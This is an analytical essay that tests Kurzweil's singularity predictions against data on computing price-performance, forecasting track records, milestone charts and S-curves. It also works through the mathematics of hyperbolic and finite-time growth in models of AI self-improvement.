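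They have a point that short-term trends can mislead. Anyone who extended AI Impacts' slow recent trend in 2015 would have expected computing to get four to eight times cheaper over the next nine years. Epoch's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 shows a 37-fold improvement. The two measures differ, but not by enough to make the pessimistic forecast accurate. Chip makers had meanwhile begun to design chips for AI, which the earlier trend could not have shown.

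But the AMD card falls more than a hundredfold short of the formula. The gap looks small only because the chart covers more than twenty powers of ten.

The early part of the series is also doubtful. Kurzweil says price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950. Nordhaus found that it improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War, then began improving much faster around the time of the war. Growth after that was uneven. AI Impacts reports from Nordhaus's data that it ran below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and at about 80 percent after 1980. Drawing a single curve through a nearly flat stretch, a jump and some uneven growth can make them look like one upward bend.

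The years since 2023 allow a cleaner test, because nobody could have fitted the formula to them. The formula predicts an eightfold gain in computing power per dollar between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much computing power at the end of that period as at the start.

Recent data cannot rule out a new paradigm that would put computing back on the curve. Without one, computing will fall far short of what the 2045 calculation requires. If Epoch's rate of 49 percent a year continued, $1,000 would buy at best about 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2045, a hundred-millionth of what the 2005 book called for. Letters from Prometheus projects only 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶.

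### Cheaper computers and more computers

Total computing power has grown much faster than price-performance because companies have been buying more chips as well as better ones. By Epoch AI's count, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from about $4 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Buyers therefore added about 40 times as much computing power in the last quarter as in the first, and most of the increase came from higher spending.

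The pace has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing power used to train individual AI models has also grown through both higher spending and cheaper computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train the leading language models is growing fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.4. The split was more even in the largest AI supercomputers, where the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025).

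In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, cheaper computing attracts more spending, which speeds up improvement. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Analysts expect these five companies to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, whereas Kurzweil forecast that the whole world would spend $1 trillion on computation in 2030.

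The faster improvement Kurzweil's equations predict hasn't followed. They imply that 16 times the spending should produce 16 times the growth rate. AI chips are only part of computing, and research takes years to pay off, so a much smaller rise would still have supported his prediction. But the annual improvement of 49 percent is below the 68 percent implied by the sixteen-month doubling time in his book. Strong demand can even slow gains in price-performance by letting sellers charge more, and Nvidia, which received most of the money, has high profit margins.

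Spending also can't keep growing this fast. The five companies' investments came to 1.33 percent of US economic output in 2025 and 2.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 percent in about seven years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle already invest more than their operations bring in.

### Scoring the forecasts

Kurzweil has attached dates to many of his predictions, so other people can check them. In late 2012, volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum about AI and forecasting, assessed 172 claims he had made in 1999 about the world of 2009. They rated 42 percent true, 46 percent false and 12 percent too vague to judge, according to Letters from Prometheus. In 2020 the same community assessed 105 of his claims about 2019 and rated 24 percent true and 67 percent false. Kurzweil himself put his accuracy at 86 percent in 2010,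 according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

The volunteers weren't experts in every field he covered, and a simple count gives a trivial claim the same weight as an important one. Still, 42 percent is a good score for specific claims made ten years ahead. He foresaw, for example, that most people would buy music, books and games without a physical object. The drop to 24 percent suggests his method is less accurate further ahead, which matters for a forecast about 2045. Many of the claims that had failed for 2009 had come true by 2020. He tends to get the direction of change right but expect it too soon, as he did with the hardware.

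### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's predictions about AI itself may not be too early. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

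Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

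Todd attributes his misses partly to not fully appreciating that on an exponential path a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Kurzweil had complained in 2001 that forecasters think in straight lines, and in this case he was right. However, the record covers only 18 months, and the worst misses were in mathematics and programming, where progress is easy to test. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

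Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has two versions, and AI is closer to meeting one than the other. His bet is on a strict Turing test, which a system could pass while failing at many jobs. Kurzweil notes that the system would even have to hide its strengths, since a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would give itself away. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has also repeatedly predicted that a machine will match people at every human ability by the same date, which is much harder. In late 2026, AI is better at mathematics than nearly all people, but most of the economy has changed little. The lack of economic change is weak evidence about AI's ability, because people and firms take time to adopt what already works. The Turing test forecast looks likely to come true, perhaps early. The broader one is still open, though far fewer people would laugh at it than in 2005.

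If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, the method will differ from the one he expected. He was counting on cheap hardware and software copied from the brain, but companies have instead trained neural networks on very large, expensive collections of chips. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to 300,000 brains by Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. The first machine to match a person at everything doesn't have to be cheap, so the missed price forecast only slightly weakens the 2029 prediction. It weakens the 2045 prediction far more, because he calculated that date from what $1,000 would buy.

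## Is technology as a whole speeding up?

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly steady percentage each year, but nobody has shown that technology as a whole is speeding up. Kurzweil needs the broader claim because computing is only one industry and he expects a singularity to change everything. His main evidence is a set of charts on which major events in evolution and history get closer together toward the present.

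### The countdown chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how many years passed before the next one. By his dates, it took two billion years to get from the first life to complex cells, but only 14 years to get from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The points fall near a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the number of years by ten. Kurzweil interprets this line as a single acceleration that continues from biology into technology.

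To show that the line didn't depend on his choice of events, he also plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more but followed the same trend. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had grouped the events on such lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which also followed the line. Modis acknowledges that the data are rough. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he writes that only twelve of his fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

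The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stops about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the present, where it implied a world-changing invention about once a week. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart of this type. He repeated the point in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), adding that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past.

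He is right that the chart can't be extended. Its time axis counts years before the present, so it can't show the future or how soon any event will come. The writer Kevin Kelly adds on his blog, The Technium, that any graph of this type seems to shoot up to infinity "now", no matter when somebody draws it.

For forecasting, Kurzweil prefers a chart with an ordinary time axis, such as one showing that each new communication technology, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took less time to reach a mass market. That is a fairer test of whether technology is speeding up, but later inventions often spread through networks built for earlier ones. A new app can reach everyone with a smartphone without anyone laying a cable, so it may spread faster than the telephone did even if the pace of invention hasn't changed.

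### A straight line from a steady world

A straight line on the milestone chart can appear even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose people made one notable invention every year for a million years. A historian wants to cover the whole period in six entries, including something recent, and picks one invention for each power of ten: a million years ago, 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago.

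| Age of the invention (years) | Years until the next one on the list |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

The historian's choices alone make each gap nine tenths of the invention's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), proves this for any even spacing on a logarithmic time line. If each event is c times as old as the next, the gap between them is the older event's age multiplied by 1 − 1/c. In the table, c is 10, so the gap is 0.9 times the older event's age. According to the post, this rule accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in the gaps between Modis's milestones.

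One reason people choose events this way is that the recent past looks more detailed. The post points out that somebody in 1600 would have listed as many major events for the previous century as we list for the twentieth. We now summarize those events as "the Reformation". The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber saw the same problem in his own work. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he observed that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within decades, then asked whether this was only a by-product of how people remember. A later version, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), puts the convergence at about 2040. It also suggests that, as a general rule, both memories and history books give the same amount of space to exponentially longer periods the further back they go.

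This weakens Kurzweil's appeal to fifteen lists. Combining lists averages out their compilers' individual quirks, but not a bias they share from all looking back from roughly the same present. A better check would compare lists from different centuries. If history is converging on a date, compilers in 1600 and 2000 should find the same one, but if memory produces the pattern, each should find a date close to their own time. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, expected thought to reach its limit in 1921, and Schmidhuber, about a century later, got 2040. These two cases used different rules and don't settle the matter, but they fit the memory explanation.

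Even so, technology clearly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, and the blog post itself attributes much of the acceleration in recorded history to population growth, since more people make more discoveries. But selection alone can produce the line, so we can't use the line to measure how much of the acceleration is real.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis used the milestones to argue for the opposite conclusion, that change is about to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is:

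change = importance / years until the next milestone

The change doubles when the gap between events halves, because it is calculated from the gap rather than measured separately. Any bias in the choice of events therefore biases the change too.

Change per milestone, calculated this way, rose exponentially for most of history. Modis fitted the data with an exponential and also with the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. Both fitted well, though the exponential overshot the last point. The formula for an S-curve shows why the two are so alike early on:

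X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

M is the ceiling, α is the steepness and t0 is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, so X is approximately the exponential M·e^(α(t − t0)). When X reaches a fraction p of the ceiling, this exponential exceeds the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 1 percent when p is 1 percent, 15 percent when p is 13 percent, and 100 percent at the midpoint.

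Modis considers 15 percent the smallest gap from exponential growth that nobody could miss. A trend that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most 13 percent of its ceiling and can grow at least another sevenfold. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he argues that it can't grow much more than that, because no growth process has a serious impact on society before it reaches about 10 percent of its final size. The lowest figure in his historical examples is 7 percent, for American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had almost replaced horses. He concludes that any trend that now looks explosive can grow only another seven- to fourteenfold, which is too little for a singularity.

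The lower limit follows from the mathematics, but the upper limit doesn't, and computing is a counterexample to it. Computers had a serious impact on society well before 2005, yet by Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar buys has since grown 11,200-fold.

Ceilings estimated from early data are also unreliable. Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population, but more than nine in ten American adults now go online. His two S-curves for world population differ far more. The one in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fitted to data since 1950, is levelling off as it reaches 9 billion in 2040. The one fitted to the past 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion in 2700.

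### Testing the dates

Modis's more useful contribution was to turn both curves into dates that people could check. The last of his 28 milestones was the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) gives these dates for the next five:

| Milestone | If the exponential continues | If growth follows the S-curve |
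|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The change per milestone grows exponentially, but the milestones also come closer together, so the growth over calendar time is hyperbolic. If this pattern had held, a new milestone would have arrived every six days by 2022, and the total change would have become infinite less than a year later.

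In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the milestones expected in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. (His tables give 2009 for the first.) By the time he wrote the paper with the full set of dates, all five were overdue. This is good evidence that the milestone line has not continued. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who had told Drum years earlier that extending the line was wrong.

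Modis now counts capable AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and the printing press, and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. That gap fits neither earlier forecast, since the exponential had predicted 14 years and the S-curve 38. Modis refitted the S-curve to 14 milestones from human history, starting with fire, and now expects the next one around 2050.

His view of how much AI matters has shifted as well. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet. By *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he expected it to add more. Both forecasts depend on when the next milestone comes, not on what AI does. The internet's score depends only on the 28 years between it and AI, so AI will score higher if the next milestone comes in less than 28 years and lower if it takes longer.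 His two fits from 2025 put that milestone 27 and 29 years after AI, so AI scores higher than the internet under one and lower under the other.

The new curve fits very closely, but it has three adjustable constants, and its bend depends on about half a dozen points. Modis acknowledges that the milestones before the Renaissance follow a simple exponential and hardly affect the result. He derived the milestones from 128 events, including 25 that he got from ChatGPT and then checked and edited.

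The test also depends on what counts as a milestone. When someone told Modis around 2012 that he should have included Facebook, he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. His 2026 list groups social media with AI and big data as the latest milestone. Anyone who gave social media a separate entry around 2009 could say that the exponential's first prediction had come true.

Modis himself has wondered whether there is any acceleration, since people remember fewer events the further back they look. He later answered that the most important events are likely to survive in memory, and that those since the Renaissance are too recent for people to have forgotten any. This addresses forgetting, but people may also overrate recent events, and the shape of his curve depends on the latest points.

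### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Modis in a comment published with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He wrote that he had already made the same point about S-curves, and that Modis had confused single paradigms, such as Moore's law, with the longer trend in price-performance. Kurzweil thought price-performance could still improve by a factor of trillions before reaching physical limits.

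Modis objects that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. He also expects long lulls between waves. But both examples had fixed limits, the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Computing must have an overall limit too, and Kurzweil agrees that physics sets one. He and Modis disagree about how far away it is, which can't be determined from the mathematics of S-curves.

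Kurzweil takes ever shorter technological generations to mean that progress is accelerating, while Modis takes them as a sign that a technology is nearing exhaustion. Modis calculates that a technology is about 87 percent exhausted when new products last only about a third as long as the longest-lived ones did. But in his table, lifetimes are equally short when the technology is only 13 percent exhausted, so the rule works only if we already know that the longest-lived generation has passed.

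Kurzweil's reply is hard to refute in general, because he can count any trend that continues as support for his law and explain any trend that levels off as a single paradigm. The law becomes testable when he names a measure in advance, as he did with calculations per dollar. It would count against him if a paradigm ran out with no successor ready, or if growth stayed slow long after a new paradigm had taken over. Neither has happened in computing. On this measure, the evidence favors Kurzweil over Modis, though growth has not sped up in the way he described to Modis.

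But the reply also narrows his claim. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that acceleration could be seen in technologies "from electronic to biological", in the amount of human knowledge and in the size of the economy. Modis was responding to a graph in Kurzweil's book when he argued that American economic output was no longer growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that output is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer covers technology as a whole.

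In his comment on the chapter, Vinge considers the critical question to be how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether research will achieve it. He doesn't rely on long trends, and neither the milestones nor the S-curves help answer this question.

### Cost trends in many technologies

Price records are better evidence than milestones, since nobody has to decide which events were important. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) compared six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, using the early part of each record to forecast the later part. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

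The two laws are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year, a constant rate, as under Moore's law. The laws' predictions differ when production stops growing. Under Wright's law, technology improves because people make more of it, and time alone has no effect. At constant output, the next doubling of cumulative production takes a little over four years, the one after that nearly nine and the next about 17, so progress slows down.

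In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked how far such trends can be trusted. They found that costs tend to fall exponentially, but at very different rates. Solar panels had become about 10 percent cheaper each year since 1980, which halves the price every six or seven years, while computer hardware improved much faster. In their model, a technology's cost changes each year by its own average percentage plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. In the simplest version, the typical forecast error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is:

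error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term under the root comes from the accumulation of shocks, and the second from misjudging the average rate. With 20 years of data and typical shocks of 15 percent, a forecast 20 years ahead will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.6, and one 40 years ahead by a factor of about 5. These errors are small compared with a thousandfold improvement, so exponential forecasts are worth making. For a technology that improves by only 3 percent a year, the errors would exceed the total improvement.

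These studies support exponential improvement better than any milestone chart does, but they don't support a general speed-up. In Farmer and Lafond's model, each technology's average rate of improvement stays constant. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. That made sense for a study of forecasting progress, but we can't conclude from the remaining 53 that technologies in general improve.

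### Stalls, reversals and the choice of measure

Some important trends have stopped. The Wright brothers flew at about 50 kilometres an hour in 1903, and an American Blackbird spy plane set the official jet speed record of about 3,530 in 1976. Speeds had doubled about every twelve years. If they had kept doubling, aeroplanes would now fly at about 65,000 kilometres an hour, well above the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. The 1976 record still stands, and the supersonic airliner Concorde, which entered service that year, retired in 2003 without a successor. Flying did become much safer and cheaper in those decades, so measuring deaths or fares instead of speed would have shown steady progress.

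Drug research became less productive for decades. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Jack Scannell and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about eightyfold. The decline stopped around 2010, but the modest recovery since has made up little of it.

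Kurzweil writes that the cost of sequencing a human genome, meanwhile, has fallen by about 99.997 percent since his 2005 book, a factor of more than 30,000. Sequencing is an information technology and shows the growth he expects. Drug development uses genetic information, but it also needs trials in which doctors wait to see whether patients get better.

Kurzweil also cites an example from software. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But this is one problem, and an expert picked it to show how much algorithms can matter.

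Evidence shows that many technologies, especially information technologies, improve exponentially for decades. The trend people see often depends on what they measure, as with aeroplanes, and the claim that all technology improves this way comes from selecting cases. Limiting the law to information technologies avoids the counterexamples, but if a technology counts as an information technology because its price falls exponentially, the law is true by definition.

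Fast progress in one technology doesn't automatically speed up the others. Suppose a project needs one day of computing followed by one day of laboratory work, and computers double in speed every year. After ten years the computing takes 84 seconds, but the project still takes just over a day, so it runs only about twice as fast. It can't get much faster unless the laboratory work speeds up too.

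## Can exponential growth produce a singularity?

Exponential growth cannot produce a mathematical singularity, because a quantity that grows exponentially is finite at every date. A quantity can become infinite at a definite time only if its percentage growth rate rises fast enough as the quantity gets larger. However, a rupture in human affairs does not require any quantity to become infinite, and even ordinary growth could cause one.

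### What the exponent does

Forecasters often describe growth that feeds on itself with one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The returns exponent, r, determines how much faster A grows as it gets larger. Doubling A doubles the speed of growth if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

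Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is 1, that factor is 1, so every doubling takes equally long. A would have to double infinitely often to become infinite, and that would take forever. When r is 2, the factor is one half. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, and all the doublings together take only two years. Every value of r above 1 gives a factor below 1, and the times then add up to a finite total. If A starts at A0, it becomes infinite at:

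t* = A0^(1−r) / (k·(r − 1))

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the same formula as the latest possible date for any process that grows at least this fast. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 1/2, for example, A grows roughly as the square of time.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models of AI research arrive at a value for r. They start from the economist Charles Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge:

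dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is positive, because new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. If AI systems do the research, labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency, A, with which they use it. Replacing L with C·A makes the exponent on A r = 1 + λ − β. This exceeds 1 if λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra digital researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of labour. Ord notes that a model of exploding intelligence is still missing.

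### Two curves that start out alike

An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough for a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote such exponents as (n + 1)/n and found that a quantity starting at 1 then follows the formula x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Setting n to 10 gives an exponent of 1.1:

dx/dt = x^1.1, so x = (10/(10 − t))^10

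The table compares this curve with the ordinary exponential e^t, which also starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate.

| t | Exponential, e^t | Hyperbolic, (10/(10 − t))^10 | Hyperbolic divided by exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10 billion | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | – |

At t = 1 the curves are only 6 percent apart. A forecaster who didn't know the true formula could match the hyperbola for longer with a slightly faster exponential. The curve e^(1.116t) stays within 7 percent of the hyperbola from t = 0 to t = 2, while x grows ninefold. With slightly noisy data, the forecaster would conclude that growth was exponential, though the singularity was only eight units of time away. The closer the exponent is to 1, the longer growth looks exponential, and an exponent of 1.01 puts the singularity at t = 100.

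Better data wouldn't help if growth later changes from exponential to hyperbolic. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes a model in which human engineers improve AI until it is as intelligent as they are, and then AI takes over the engineering. Progress is proportional to the engineer's intelligence, so AI grows exactly exponentially until the handover and hyperbolically after it. As an illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that processor speed doubles every 18 months and that people start 100 times ahead of machines. The exponential phase then lasts ten years, and the singularity follows about two years and two months later.

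No measurement from those first ten years could reveal the hyperbola. An exponential record is therefore compatible with a later singularity but is not evidence for one. The singularity in this model comes entirely from two assumptions: that AI will take over the research, and that the rate of progress will be proportional to the AI's intelligence. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, the AI never becomes infinitely intelligent.

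### Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge

Vinge's 1993 essay contained no equations, but Moravec supplied some in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite as time, t, rises from negative values to zero. He also tried a more realistic version in which people keep working and computers gradually overtake them, which also ended in a singularity.

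Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. When speed was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential. When speed was proportional to the square of knowledge, which could happen if computers became both faster and more numerous, the singularity returned. This surprised him, because he had expected no singularity for assumptions between the linear and exponential ones.

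Four years later he found that a small change to the growth equation can determine whether x becomes infinite in finite time. If dx/dt = x·(1 + log x), with natural logarithms and x = 1 at t = 0, then x = e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential that never becomes infinite. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) makes x infinite at t = 1.

The three men discussed these equations in 2003, and Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity. If k now stands for knowledge, it is:

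dk/dt = k·(1 + log k)

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes at length Kurzweil's argument about networks. The internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n·log n. Kurzweil saw no good theoretical reason for raising knowledge to a power above 1. According to Ord, he also found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

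The network argument makes a logarithm plausible, but a network's value to its users is not the same as the speed of research. A hyperbolic equation must fail at some point because the world is finite, but it may still be accurate until then. Sandberg makes this reply to economists who rule out exponents above 1 because nobody can acquire infinite knowledge in a finite time. He sees no reason why a simplified model must hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theories stop applying. Kurzweil's own double exponential also fails in a finite world, since it passes the physical limits of computing before 2100.

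His second feedback loop, in which better computers attract more spending, is harder to reconcile with his rejection of an infinity. His equations leave this link out, and Sandberg points out that they would have a finite-time singularity if knowledge did increase spending. More exactly, this happens if spending rises with any positive power of knowledge, however small, but not if it rises only with the logarithm of knowledge.

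In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil explained that his singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to the point of infinite density at the centre.

### The integral test

Ord asks what happens when the speed of growth depends on A in some other way than through a power. He writes the speed as f(A), any function of A that stays positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from A0 to infinity takes:

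t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

There is a singularity at t* if and only if this integral is finite. Jafari and colleagues use the same test, called the Osgood criterion.

For f(A) = A·log A, the integral is infinite. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take forever. For f(A) = A·(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... never exceeds 1.65. Both kinds of growth eventually overtake every exponential, but only the second reaches infinity in a finite time.

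A process that reaches a singularity can stay far smaller than one that doesn't until just before the singularity. By t = 5, Moravec's double exponential has reached about 10⁶⁴, while the hyperbola with exponent 1.1 is at 1,024. By t = 9, the double exponential is at about 10³⁵¹⁹ and the hyperbola is at ten billion. The hyperbola takes the lead only in an extremely short interval before its singularity at t = 10.

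Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, but only if f(A) falls in a narrow range. Ord thinks one function in that range, A·log A, could arise in practice. It would if A were the number of AI researchers and each became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of that number by learning from the others' work. This is Kurzweil's network argument, which Ord worked out independently. But duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of the range, and Ord would treat it as a minor case if AI improved continuously.

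### Improvement in rounds

A differential equation assumes that every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the next one. But AI developers must design, train and deploy a model before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, a step can last months or years.

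For improvement in rounds, the equation becomes:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the capability after n rounds, and each round adds f(A) to it. If every round takes equally long, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 2, its next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A² with the same starting value, has a solution that becomes infinite halfway through the first round.

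A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics, and proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

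Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, a far larger factor each time, there is no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A, then A becomes infinite after about 100 years. It gains only about 69 in the first half of that time and about 460 in the first 99 percent, and the rest comes in the last year. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends on whether the time needed for each round shrinks to zero, and how quickly, and hardly at all on the size of the gains.

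In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that a literal singularity requires the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and that he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting this. Felten's condition is necessary but not sufficient. If A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in yearly rounds, it doubles once in the first year, then two, four and eight times in the following years. The average doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each round still takes a year, so A is finite in every year. Felten also considers faster-than-exponential growth almost unknown in nature or society. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that population and economic output have grown that way over the long run.

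### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a process in which the generation time does shrink. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that computing costs halve every four years as long as human computer scientists do the work. Once there are enough machines to equal that whole community, the number of researchers doubles and the halving time falls to two years. The cheaper machines then add still more researchers.

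Ord reduces the idea to a simple series. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If speed doubles with each generation, computers would be infinitely fast after four years. Ord reports Moravec's finding that there is also a singularity if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then last 2 years, 1/2, 2/9 and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds last 2 years, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and the total is infinite.

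Now suppose that each round takes at least one month, because engineers need time to make and install new chips however quickly they design them. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, and from then on speed doubles once a month.

| Years from the start | Speed, no minimum | Speed, minimum of one month | Speed, minimum of six months |
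|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
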